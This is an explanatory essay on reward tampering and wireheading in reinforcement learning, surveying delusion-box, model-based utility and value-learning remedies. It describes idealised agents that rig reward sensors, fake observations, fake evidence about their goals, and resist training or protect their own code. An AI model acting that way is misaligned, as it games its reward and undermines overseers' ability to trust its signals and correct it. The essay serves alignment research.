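# Agents That Treat Reward as Evidence About Their Goal

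## What does it mean to treat reward as evidence?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from numerical rewards. The designers arrange for high rewards to follow results they like and low rewards to follow results they dislike, and the learning algorithm shifts the system's behaviour towards whatever brought high rewards. A system that maximises its rewards can raise them by doing its task, but also by interfering with the equipment that produces them. In one family of proposed remedies, the agent treats its reward as evidence about something else, usually how good the state of the world is, and acts to bring about good states. It then gains nothing by interfering with the equipment, just as someone who wants a warm house gains nothing by holding the thermometer over a candle.

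### The chess player and its sensor

The basic vocabulary comes from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018). An agent is whatever learns and decides, and its environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which carries some information about the state of the environment, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The agent aims to maximize the total reward it can expect over the long run.

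In chess, the actions are moves and the observations are board positions. The natural rewards are 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a draw or an unfinished game. Sutton and Barto warn against extra rewards for capturing pieces, since an agent might learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) also lets the chess player modify its own sensors. A moderately intelligent agent with these rewards tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one works out that it can make the reward sensor report 1 permanently, whatever happens on the board. This is usually called wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their own brains through an electrode.

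To describe what goes wrong, Everitt and Hutter separate two numbers that the textbook treats as one. A principal, here the chess judge, looks at the state of the world, s, and sends out an inner reward, u(s). The function u is the judge's utility function, which gives every state a number, 1 if the agent has won and -1 if it has lost. The agent receives only the observed reward, which is the inner reward after it has passed through the sensor. An intact sensor delivers the judge's -1 as -1, but a rigged sensor turns every number into 1. The signal (the number the agent receives) then no longer depends on its referent (the state of the board that the number was meant to report).

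An ordinary reinforcement learner ranks its actions by expected observed reward, which is the sum of each reward it might see multiplied by the probability of seeing it. Suppose the chess player expects to win 60 per cent of its games and lose the rest. Honest play is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (-1) = 0.2, while rigging the sensor is worth 1. The agent rigs the sensor, and this is not an error, because the board affects the sum only through the rewards the agent expects to observe.

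Sutton and Barto exclude this case by assumption. They place the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task, so they require it to be beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily. The agent may know exactly how its reward is computed but cannot rewrite the computation. This assumption is reasonable for a program that can only move game pieces, but much less safe for a system that acts in the same building, or on the same computer, as the machinery that scores it.

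### Two readings of a reward

On the constitutive reading, reward is the good that the agent seeks. The textbook states this as the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal that the agent receives. On this view, an agent whose sensor is rigged to report the maximum reward achieves its goal perfectly, because the goal is the signal it receives.

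On the evidential reading, reward is evidence of a good other than itself. The most recent defence of this view is de Font-Reaulx's talk *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), which is primarily about human and animal minds. De Font-Reaulx points out that standard reinforcement learning uses reward both to correct the agent's estimates and as the quantity being estimated.

In temporal-difference learning, a common learning rule, the agent both learns from reward and predicts it. The agent keeps an estimate, V, of the future reward it expects from each situation. When it moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r, it computes an error, r + V(s′) - V(s), and adds that error to V(s). For example, a mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese. If the sound's estimated value was 0, the cheese gives a reward of 1, and the mouse expects no further reward, then the error is 1 and the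 sound's estimated value rises to 1.

De Font-Reaulx proposes that in natural agents, the mind tries to obtain a hidden quantity, called basic value in the talk, and that reward signals are observations of it, just as retinal signals are observations of an object's distance. Vision uses the retinal signal to form a belief about the distance, not about the retina. The textbook model is then a special case in which signal and value always match. In its simplest setting, the learning rule still works if the signal is right on average. If the signal is systematically wrong, learning goes wrong too. For example, if healthy eating has basic value but the signal tracks sugar, no amount of experience will correct the estimates.

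On this view, a rational agent has no reason to wirehead, because manufactured reward is misleading evidence about its goal. De Font-Reaulx compares it to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. But an agent that took every observed reward at face value would rig its sensor, read a 1 and conclude that the world was now excellent. Calling reward "evidence" does not by itself prevent this, so the agent also needs a way to avoid learning from evidence it has corrupted.

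Whether people treat reward as evidence is also disputed. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* holds that human brains treat reward signals as evidence about their owners' values and learn about those values by roughly ordinary reasoning. A critic responding to its predecessor, *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought*, objects that someone who expects to enjoy a thing and finds it disappointing has learned about the thing, and that someone whose tastes shift with age has changed values rather than discovered them. The objection has less force against an artificial agent such as Everitt and Hutter's chess player, because their model stipulates what the rewards are evidence about, namely the judge's utility function.

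### What satisfies a goal

The difference between the readings is easier to state using the philosophical term "satisfaction condition". The satisfaction condition of a desire is what must be true for the desire to be fulfilled, whether or not the person who has it believes it is fulfilled. In *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, Farokhi Kakesh (2023) defends what she calls the standard view, on which a desire for something to be true is fulfilled if and only if it is true.

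Someone who wants a letter to arrive has what she wanted once it drops through the door, even if she is abroad and doesn't know it. If a neighbour falsely tells her that it has come, she may feel relieved, but she doesn't have what she wanted. Someone who wants to believe that the letter has arrived gets all he wanted from the neighbour's lie, but not from a real letter he hasn't seen. The two people might behave identically on an ordinary morning, when both go and look at the mat, and they differ only when what they believe about the letter can differ from what has happened.

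Farokhi Kakesh draws the same distinction, between a desire being satisfied and a person feeling satisfied. A football fan's desire that a team win the World Cup is satisfied when the team wins, even if the fan never hears about it. A blindfolded diner who enjoys a convincing imitation of chocolate cake feels satisfied, but the desire for chocolate cake is not. So feeling satisfied is neither necessary nor sufficient for a desire to be satisfied. Philosophers have rival theories about the harder question of what makes a desire a desire for one thing rather than another.

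This distinction doesn't require the chess player to have feelings, because we can ask of any formal objective what must be true for it to score highly. The judge's utility function requires the agent to win. The ordinary reinforcement learner's objective requires the observed reward to be 1, and winning is only one way to bring that about. Everitt and Hutter compare this difference to Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a device that gives its user the most pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. A reward maximiser would plug itself in, while an agent that maximises utility over states of the world would decline.

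### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out how soon an idealised reward maximiser with unlimited computing power would turn to such a device. They put a delusion box between the agent and the rest of its environment. The box runs a program that the agent writes, which can alter observations before they reach the agent. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. But reward is part of the observation, so the agent can write a program that replaces it with the maximum, 1, on every step.

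The agent does not begin with the knowledge that there is a box. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Trying the box is worth at least P, since a real box pays 1 and the worst that can happen without one is 0. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 - P) × 1, which generously allows the agent a perfect reward in every world that has no box. The agent therefore uses the box no later than the moment when

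P > P × r̄ + (1 - P), or equivalently P > 1/(2 - r̄).

On this scale, the chess player gets 0 for a loss and 1 for a win. If it wins 60 per cent of its games, r̄ is 0.6, and it will have switched to the box by the time P passes about 0.71. If it wins 90 per cent, the figure is about 0.91. Success at the real task delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, because exploration can push P as close to 1 as one likes, as Hibbard (2012) observes in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Only an agent that already expected perfect reward from honest play would have nothing to gain by switching.

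Hibbard also notes that these arguments fall short of complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau label them "statements" and "arguments". This matters little for the reward-seeking agent, because its case is simple. More surprisingly, they argue that an agent whose utility is 1 when it reaches a goal and 0 otherwise would also use the box. Its goal is a condition on its observations, so it programs the box to show it the shortest sequence of observations that meets the condition. An agent that seeks to predict its inputs correctly uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. Of the four agents they studied, only the one that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids constant use of the box, since it can learn nothing from a program it wrote itself. Giving an agent a goal therefore doesn't prevent this behavior if what the agent observes determines whether the goal is met.

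A deluded agent can still be dangerous. The reward maximiser needs to overwrite only its reward, so it can keep receiving accurate information about everything else. Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reward maximiser with a delusion box has the same best policy as an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code, because once its reward is secure, all it has left to do is protect the arrangement.

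### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) replace the loose idea of wireheading with a more careful classification. In most real systems, a reward function, typically a computer program, takes in information about the world and outputs a number. An agent can corrupt this process by tampering with the program or its input.

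Reward function tampering means improperly influencing the program that computes reward, its output, or the feedback that trains it. In one hypothetical example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer learns to write its own update and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum. Input tampering means feeding the program false information without changing the program itself. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. The car's reward function still works exactly as its designers wrote it, giving reward when the GPS indicates that the car has arrived.

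Everitt and Hutter's chess player is an example of function tampering, since it overrides the reward after the judge has sent it. Everitt and colleagues class the delusion box as input tampering because they picture the box enclosing both the agent and its reward function. Unlike function tampering, input tampering can deprive the agent of accurate observations it may need. This happens when the agent and the reward function share the same observations.

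Both kinds of tampering differ from gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward function without interfering with anything. The chess player that collects pieces and loses the game is gaming its reward. The distinction depends on what the designers intended, because a mathematical description of states, actions and rewards doesn't specify which part of the world counts as the reward function. A design that removes every motive to tamper can still reward the agent for the wrong thing.

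### Specification and training

Designs that treat reward as evidence raise two questions. The first is whether they specify goals that only outcomes can satisfy, so that an agent meant to win a game must actually win it and no arrangement of sensors, records or beliefs can satisfy the goal instead. The second is whether neural networks trained on such objectives acquire those goals.

The agents of Ring and Orseau, and of Everitt and Hutter, are defined by a formula for what they maximise, so they maximise it by definition. A neural network instead gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the network to increase a quantity called the training objective. The resulting policy may pursue a different goal from the one this objective specifies, if it pursues any. Everitt and colleagues analyse only outer alignment, which concerns the training objective, and not what a trained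 model goes on to optimise.

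## How does utility over world states remove the motive to tamper?

The oldest remedies for reward tampering change what the agent's objective depends on. Designers give the agent a fixed utility function, which it uses to score possible futures. The function's input might be the agent's observations, its beliefs or the state of the world, and the designers' choice of input determines which kinds of tampering can still raise the score.

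### Scoring whole histories

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argues that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. One of Dewey's alternatives is the observation-utility maximiser. Its designers supply a function, U, that assigns a score to every complete history of the agent's actions and observations. For each available action, the agent averages the scores of all possible histories, weighted by their probability given that action. It then takes the action with the highest average.

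When this agent considers a plan to seize its reward equipment, it uses its current U to score the history the plan would produce. If U gives a low score to histories in which the agent seizes the equipment and stops working, the plan scores badly, whatever signal the equipment sends afterwards. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) remark in *Embedded Agency* that an advanced reinforcement learner will work against each safeguard its designers try against wireheading, but that observation-utility agents don't have this problem.

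The motive to tamper vanishes only if U depends on more than the agent's observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which used the delusion box in section 1, also has a fixed utility function, but it depends only on observations. The agent prefers early success, so reaching the goal after n steps is worth 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose that honest work takes ten steps, making it worth 2⁻¹⁰, and that the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal takes seven. Programming the box to show that sequence is worth at least P × 2⁻⁷, where P is the probability that the box exists. The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/8.

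A history also contains the agent's actions, so a function of the history can withhold reward from an agent that faked its observations. Everitt and colleagues, who call Dewey's design a history-based reward, show that whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is in principle a history-based reward function that gives the agent no reason to tamper with the function's inputs. The full record of actions and observations shows which policy the agent has followed, so the function can give reward only as long as the agent follows the right one.

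In their example, an agent on a small grid should push a diamond into a goal area. The agent can see only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it appears to see in the goal area. By stepping on a special square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, as if it had taped a picture to its camera lens. An ordinary reinforcement learner does best by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to look at the goal area. The fake diamonds have no value under a history-based function that rewards only one step up, one step to the right and then a stop.

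As Everitt and colleagues admit, this is not much use in practice. Anyone who could write that function would already know the right policy and could program it directly. Designers want a function that recognises finished work however the agent went about it, which is hard to write if the agent can influence how its observations relate to the work. Progress on the general theory doesn't help with this difficulty. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives what appears to be the first rigorous treatment of a general class of utility functions over histories, for agents resembling AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal of a reinforcement learner. It explains how to define the best policy for such a function, but not which function to write.

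### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard begins with how people avoid deluding themselves. He can't see his dogs as he writes, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He judges from his mental model of the house that they are reasonably happy. If he watches a film that evening, he will see and hear false information, but it won't change what he believes about the dogs.

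The corresponding agent computes its utility in two steps. It first looks for the model of its environment that best explains its history, h:

λ(h) = the program q that maximises P(h | q) × ρ(q).

P(h | q) is the probability that the program q would have produced the observations in h, given the agent's actions. For instance, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The other term, ρ(q), is the program's prior probability. Hibbard halves it for each extra bit of the program's length, which favours short explanations.

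The agent then computes utility from the internal states of the winning program:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z), summed over z.

Each z is one possible course of events inside the model. The agent can't observe z directly, so it weights the utility of each possibility, u_q(h, z), by that possibility's probability given everything the agent has done and seen. Observations affect the result only as evidence about z. The history must include actions because otherwise the agent could not learn that some of its actions corrupt its observations.

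### An agent with a hidden variable to guess

Hibbard's first example is a world with three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. With probability 0.99, s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value. The agent's actions don't affect any of the variables.

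The agent has two observation variables, o and p, which normally show s and v. It also has a switch, its delusion box, and while the switch is on, o and p show whatever the agent chooses. At every step the agent guesses true or false, and it scores 1 if the guess equals the environment variable that o and p do not show. The designers have to express the goal by this description because, when they write it, the agent hasn't yet learned what variables its world contains.

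In a training phase, the agent works out the world's structure. With the switch off, o and p usually repeat a seven-step sequence. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so the world must contain at least one more variable to track the position in the sequence. If the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the sequence usually resumes without losing its place, so the position must be stored in something the agent doesn't observe directly. The shortest model that fits all this has three variables that behave like s, r and v. Of these, r is the only one that never appears in o or p, so it matches the description in the goal.

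After training, a guess about whether r is true is worth the probability that the guess is correct. The agent's best guess is worth 0.5 if it knows nothing about r and 1 if it is certain. Faking observations can't raise the value of the guess, because the agent's model accounts for the fact that, while the switch is on, o and p show values the agent chose, which tell it nothing about r.

Faking makes the agent's guesses less accurate. With the switch off, the agent sees s and knows that r will have the same value one step later, so it always guesses correctly. With the switch on, it has to calculate the sequence forward from its last accurate observation, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of a reversal that it can't see. Its chance of guessing correctly soon falls to 99 per cent, then to about 66 per cent after a hundred steps, and approaches 50 per cent in the long run. The agent therefore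 leaves the switch off.

This reason not to tamper depends on the occasional reversals in s. If s always obeyed its rule, an agent that had learned the rule and the current position in the sequence could calculate r from then on, and Hibbard notes that it would then put no extra value on continued observation. It would neither gain nor lose by faking its observations, so any slight convenience could lead it to do so. That would be harmless if its model were perfect, but if the model were wrong, the agent would lose the evidence that could correct it.

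The agent stays honest even when its goal concerns a variable it can see, as in Hibbard's second example. The variable s takes a new random value every four steps, and the agent tries to predict it one step ahead. An honest agent is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875, while an agent that keeps its switch on averages 0.5. The designers describe the target as the environment variable that is observed. If the agent overwrites its observation, o, for a step or two and then stops, the old value comes back. The agent learns from this that s and o are separate, and that the description fits s rather than o, which it controls.

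Hibbard acknowledges that these two examples are not a general proof. They also assume that the agent has learned an accurate model. Hibbard argues that this is very likely in the first example, but he cannot guarantee it, because a run of coincidences could always lead the agent to a false model.

### The inner-state theorem

Everitt and Hutter reduce the idea to a single formula. Their utility agent ranks each action a by

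V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × u(s), summed over states s,

where B(s | a) is the probability, according to the agent, that a leads to the state s. Observed reward does not appear in the formula. For the chess player of section 1, honest play is again worth 0.2. If it rigs its sensor and then plays as well as before, its expected utility is still 0.2. If rigging the sensor takes so much time that it is certain to lose, its expected utility is -1.

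This calculation assumes that u depends only on the chess board. The state s, however, describes the whole world, including the sensor. Everitt and Hutter therefore divide s into two parts. One part, d, is the condition of the sensor, which determines how it converts the judge's inner reward into the observed reward. They call everything else the inner state. Their theorem applies to any utility function that gives the same value to two states whenever they differ only in d. For such a function,

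V(a) = Σ B(inner state | a) × u(inner state), summed over inner states.

The proof takes one line. For a given inner state, u is the same whatever condition the sensor is in, so the agent can add up the probabilities of those conditions, and the sensor drops out of the expected utility. Two actions that give the same probabilities for the board therefore have the same expected utility, whatever they do to the sensor.

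Under the theorem, the agent has no motive to tamper, but it also has no motive to keep the sensor working. Everitt and Hutter's agent acts only once, so it has no later decisions that good information could improve. Hibbard's agent must guess again at every step, so corrupted observations make it perform worse. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that he considers his utility functions different in spirit from theirs, although they think a similar argument covers both.

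An approximate version of the theorem covers cases where the sensor's condition has a small effect on utility. If changing that condition can never move u by more than ε, then V(a) is within ε of its value with the sensor intact. An agent would therefore give up at most ε of real utility to tamper. On the chess scale, which runs from -1 to 1, an ε of 0.05 means that the agent would give up at most 2.5 percentage points of its chance of winning.

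Everitt and Hutter also suggest building such functions by writing the state as a long string of bits, scoring every stretch of a given length with a small function, and adding up the scores. If the sensor occupies only a short part of the string, rigging it can't change the total by much. For this to work, the string must be laid out somewhat like the world it describes, and the designers must care roughly equally about all parts of that world, so that a happy person counts the same wherever she lives. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether these assumptions are plausible. The second assumption fits their chess player badly, since everything its judge cares about is on one small board.

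### A utility function that endorses tampering

The theorem's condition is essential, as Everitt and Hutter show with a counterexample. Let u′(s) be the score that the judge gives to the state s, and define the agent's utility as

u(s) = d(u′(s)).

Suppose a utility agent's utility function is the observed reward, which is the judge's score after it has passed through the sensor. This is a valid function of world states, because the state includes both the board and the sensor. But it equals 1 in every state where the sensor is stuck at 1, so the agent rigs its sensor, just as the ordinary reinforcement learner does.

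So defining a utility function over states of the world isn't enough to remove the motive to tamper. The reward an agent receives is part of the state of the world, just as the position of a king on a chess board is, and a utility function can value either. The man in section 1 who wanted to believe that his letter had arrived also cared about a state of the world, namely the state of his own mind.

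*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* draws this distinction by sorting agents by whether they assign utility to states of their environment, their own internal states or their observations. A bot that cares only about being happy, for example, assigns utility to its internal states. The reward-counting agent assigns utility to its observations, even though its utility function formally takes in the whole state of the world. To rule out such functions, designers must identify which parts of the agent's description of the world represent the reward equipment and make sure that the utility function ignores them.

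### Rewarding beliefs

A utility function over the true state of the world is also an idealisation, because an agent has access only to its beliefs about that state. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat Hibbard's proposal as a belief-based reward, in which the reward function takes the agent's belief state as input instead of its raw observations. The agent uses a predictive model to forecast its observations, and the belief state summarises the parts of its history that matter for those forecasts. The belief state might be a list of probabilities for different hidden states, or the internal state of a neural network.

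A causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, can help identify what an agent has a motive to influence. If no chain of arrows leads from the agent's actions through a component to its reward, the agent can't increase its reward by altering that component, so it has no motive to try. A chain of arrows shows only that the agent might have a motive. An ordinary reinforcement learner has such a chain running through the equipment that turns states of the world into observations, which is how taping diamonds to a lens can increase its reward.

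Basing reward on beliefs solves this problem only if the belief state represents progress on the intended task and the reward function interprets it correctly. Otherwise the agent could seek out belief states that the function misinterprets and collect reward for work it knows it hasn't done.

The belief state can't hold more information than the agent's history, so some observations must reveal how the task is going. Also, if the agent learns its model by predicting observations, keeping track of the task helps the model predict only if some possible future observation would reveal the task's progress. The diamond world meets both requirements. The agent's view is clear at the start, and an attempt to add a fifth fake object removes all the fakes, so remembering where the real diamonds are helps the model predict the view.

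Another problem arises if the agent's model changes. Suppose an agent's belief state consists of two probabilities and its reward equals the first. Its current model lists the probability of state 1 first, so if the agent is 90 per cent sure that the world is in state 1, its belief state is (0.9, 0.1) and it receives a reward of 0.9. After further training, the model might list the same probabilities in the opposite order. The belief state would then be (0.1, 0.9) and the reward 0.1, so the agent would do best by bringing about state 2. The agent may start to undo its own work even though neither the world nor the reward function has changed. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency.

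An agent that accounts for this danger when it plans may have a motive to preserve its current model, since a later version of itself with a different model might pursue a different objective. It could then resist training that would make its beliefs more accurate. Alternatively, it could make sure that every change to the model comes with a matching change to the reward function.

Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that ignores the danger and plans as though its current model would guide all its future actions. This agent has no motive to influence later models if its reward function is fixed and its model affects the world only through its actions. It will accept new training but may then abandon its earlier plans, so its designers still have to keep the reward function matched to the model.

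### The cost of writing the function

Matching a utility function to a learned model is difficult to do even once. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. In chess, designers know the whole environment and can define utility directly in terms of board positions. If they know nothing about the environment, they can't define a model-based utility function at all. The physical world falls in between, because designers know that it contains people, companies and crops but can't say in advance how a learned model will represent them.

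In this middle case, the designers must write a specification and leave the agent to find whatever fits it. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The specification might include Smith's name, address and photographs, and the agent has to find what corresponds to Smith in its model, and then what corresponds to his health. If it finds no suitable match or several candidates, it either fails or keeps learning to look for a better match. As it learns, it may also match the specification to something new. Hibbard assumes that matching algorithms exist but doesn't describe them. Section 6 discusses whether a variable that fits the specification really refers to Smith's health.

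An inaccurate model can also mislead the agent. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives this objection little weight because such an agent would have much simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair reply for errors about things any agent needs to recognise, such as pistols. It is weaker when the only error is in how the goal is matched to the model, because an agent could predict the world very well and still attach "healthy" to the wrong variable.

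Everitt and Hutter, who recommend learning the utility function, give two reasons why writing one by hand is hard. Many tasks involve high-level concepts, such as making people happy, that nobody knows how to define precisely. And since the agent evaluates the function, it has to work with the agent's own representation of the world. If that representation is a neural network, the designers may be unable to read it. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems, because a person who can tell good results from bad ones can give rewards without defining anything.

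Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, still defends model-based utility functions as the way to avoid self-delusion, but similarly argues that people can't adequately describe their values by any set of rules, and that AI systems should learn those values statistically instead. An agent that takes its values from people could then get easy utility by changing the people, which Hibbard calls corrupting the reward generator. To prevent this, he proposes a utility function that judges outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. An agent with this function could, for instance, judge the future by the values people held before it could alter them.

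## How can an agent learn from reward without pursuing it?

An agent has no motive to tamper with its reward equipment if its utility function ignores that equipment, but someone has to write that function. With value learning, designers don't have to write it, because the agent starts out unsure of its utility function and learns about it from evidence. If the evidence is a reward signal, people can steer the agent as easily as they can steer an ordinary reinforcement learner. But an agent that learns its goals from evidence may have a reason to fake the evidence so that it points to goals that are easy to reach.

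### A pool of possible utility functions

The value learner that Dewey proposes in *Learning What to Value* extends the observation-utility maximiser of section 2. Instead of a single utility function, the designers supply a pool of them, along with a rule that gives each function U a probability, P(U | h), in light of a complete history h. The agent ranks its actions by

V(a) = Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h),

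where the first sum runs over histories and the second over the pool. The agent can learn a utility function that it doesn't know at the start, as long as its designers can say what counts as evidence about that function.

The formula scores each history by the beliefs the agent would hold at the end of it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows why this matters with a thought experiment from a comedy sketch. An agent thinks it is equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. If it judged every outcome by its current, evenly divided beliefs, a cake baked after hearing "cake" would be worth 0.5, and three deaths caused after hearing "death" would be worth 1.5, so asking would be worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking would be worth 1.5, so the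 agent wouldn't ask. Under Dewey's formula, a cake baked after hearing "cake" counts in full, as do three deaths caused after hearing "death". Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

This doesn't solve every version of the problem. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but its rule for P(U | h) responds only to hearing the answer. If it asks, it makes one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its beliefs stay divided and causing three deaths is worth 1.5. So it causes three deaths to avoid hearing an answer it already expects. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have given up some utility to ask.

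Ordinary Bayesian beliefs about facts can't be steered in this way. Someone who expects tomorrow's evidence to make her more confident, on average, should be more confident already. Armstrong asks the same of beliefs about values. For every utility function u and every action a,

the expected value of P(u) after a = P(u) now.

Armstrong calls this conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn, because an answer can move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or to 1, provided the agent considers the two moves equally likely. Armstrong does not offer a general way to build agents that satisfy the condition.

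### Beliefs about rewards and beliefs about utility

Everitt and Hutter supply a construction for an agent that makes a single decision, which they call value reinforcement learning (VRL). As in section 1, the sensor turns the judge's inner reward, u(s), into the observed reward,

r = d(u(s)),

where d is the sensor's condition, which they call the delusion function. The new element is that the agent doesn't know u. It has two sets of beliefs instead.

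The beliefs labelled B are about what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s. A reinforcement learner that plans with a model of the world needs only these beliefs.

The beliefs labelled C concern what the judge values. C(u) is the probability that u is the judge's true utility function. These probabilities imply how likely it is that a given state is really worth r:

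C(r | s) = the total probability of all functions u for which u(s) = r.

B(r | s) is the agent's probability of observing reward r in state s, and C(r | s) is its probability that the inner reward there is r. The two differ when the sensor fails. If the sensor is stuck at 1, the agent can be certain of observing a 1, so B(1 | s) is 1. But if it has no idea which positions are wins, and there are three possible rewards, C(1 | s) may be 1/3.

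The agent learns by Bayes' rule. When it receives r in state s, it discards every function that gives s some other value, and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1:

C(u | s, r) = C(u) / C(r | s) if u(s) = r, and 0 otherwise.

Strictly, this rule is correct for the inner reward, which the agent never sees. Everitt and Hutter use the observed reward instead, so the agent treats whatever reward it receives as accurate. They later justify this by arguing that an agent under their constraint has no reason to interfere with the sensor.

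Each action then gets the value

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s), summed over s, r and u.

This resembles Dewey's formula. The agent predicts what state an action will lead to and what reward it will see, works out what it would then believe about the judge's values, and scores the state by those beliefs.

### Why learning from reward is not enough

Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent ranking its actions by this formula is the same agent as a reward maximiser, even though it scores states of the world and uses rewards only as evidence.

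The proof takes a particular state s and a particular observed reward r. After receiving r, the agent has discarded every function that does not give s the value r. All the surviving functions agree that s is worth exactly r, so their weighted average is also r:

Σ C(u | s, r) × u(s) = r, summed over u.

Putting r back into the formula for V(a) leaves

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r,

which is the expected observed reward. (The pool must contain at least one function that fits each reward the agent might see, or the posterior is undefined.) This makes precise the worry in section 1 about an agent that takes every reward at face value. If reward is evidence of value and the agent never doubts it, then more reward always means more believed value.

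In Everitt and Hutter's worked example, a chess-playing agent can end up in a neutral position or a lost one, and it can put its sensor in any condition. It considers two possible utility functions, both of which assign 0 to the neutral position. For a loss, u₁ assigns -1 and u₂ assigns 1, as if the judge wanted the agent to lose. The true function is u₁, which the agent considers more likely, with C(u₁) = 2/3 and C(u₂) = 1/3.

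Suppose the agent loses on purpose with its sensor stuck at 1. It will certainly observe a 1 in a lost position. Only u₂ fits that observation, so the agent will become certain that u₂ is the true function and that losing is worth 1. Heading for the neutral position with an intact sensor is worth 0, so the agent loses and rigs its sensor. It has to do both, because a faked 1 in a neutral position would fit neither function in its pool.

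Everitt and Hutter note that an agent might infer people's values from their actions or from the advice they give it, instead of from reward. Their framework covers both cases if r stands for the action or advice. As with reward, the agent could tamper with what it sees to learn a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

### Forbidding actions that bias the evidence

The remedy uses the gap between B and C. Everitt and Hutter call an action consistency-preserving if, for every state s that it might lead to and every reward r,

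B(r | s) = C(r | s).

The agent may choose only among such actions. Suppose it is in a lost position, where its beliefs about utility imply a 2/3 chance of -1 and a 1/3 chance of 1. If it leaves the sensor intact and loses, it predicts rewards with those same probabilities, so the action is allowed. If it makes the sensor always read 1, it predicts a reward of 1 for certain. This doesn't match its beliefs about utility, so the action is ruled out.

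For the constraint to be useful, B and C must agree whenever the sensor is intact, and Everitt and Hutter assume that they do. Every action that leaves the sensor intact then satisfies the constraint. Forbidding tampering outright would be ideal, but someone would have to recognise a tampered sensor in the agent's description of the world, which designers may be unable to read. To compare the two probabilities, designers only need to be able to query the agent's beliefs, and they need not foresee which of the agent's movements might corrupt its sensors.

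Consistency-preserving actions conserve expected ethics. For any state that such an action might lead to, the expected posterior probability of u is

Σ B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) = Σ B(r | s) × C(u) / C(r | s), where the second sum includes only rewards r equal to u(s).

Exactly one reward equals u(s), and for that reward B(r | s) and C(r | s) are equal and cancel, leaving the prior, C(u). In the example, an honest loss gives the agent a 2/3 chance of seeing -1 and becoming certain of u₁, and a 1/3 chance of seeing 1 and ruling out u₁. Its expected probability for u₁ is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3, as before. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change your belief about whether there is milk, though seeing a carton should. Tampering is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door.

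The no-wireheading theorem follows by substitution. In the formula for V(a), the terms that involve r add up to the expected posterior, which for a permitted action is the prior:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), summed over s and u.

The agent no longer uses the observed reward to choose among permitted actions. It prefers those that lead to states it already considers good, as the utility agent of section 2 does with a known utility function. An honest loss is worth 2/3 × (-1) + 1/3 × 1 = -1/3, and the neutral position is worth 0, so the agent no longer tries to lose.

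### A slip in the worked example

Everitt and Hutter also state that fixing the sensor at 0 preserves consistency in this example, as does swapping 1 and -1 while leaving 0 alone. This is true in the neutral position, where the inner reward is 0 and neither change matters, but both changes fail the definition in the lost position. Fixing the sensor at 0 makes a reward of 0 certain, although 0 is impossible under both functions in the pool. Swapping the signs turns the likelier reward, -1, into 1, so the agent predicts a 1 with probability 2/3, although its beliefs about utility give a 1 a probability of only 1/3.

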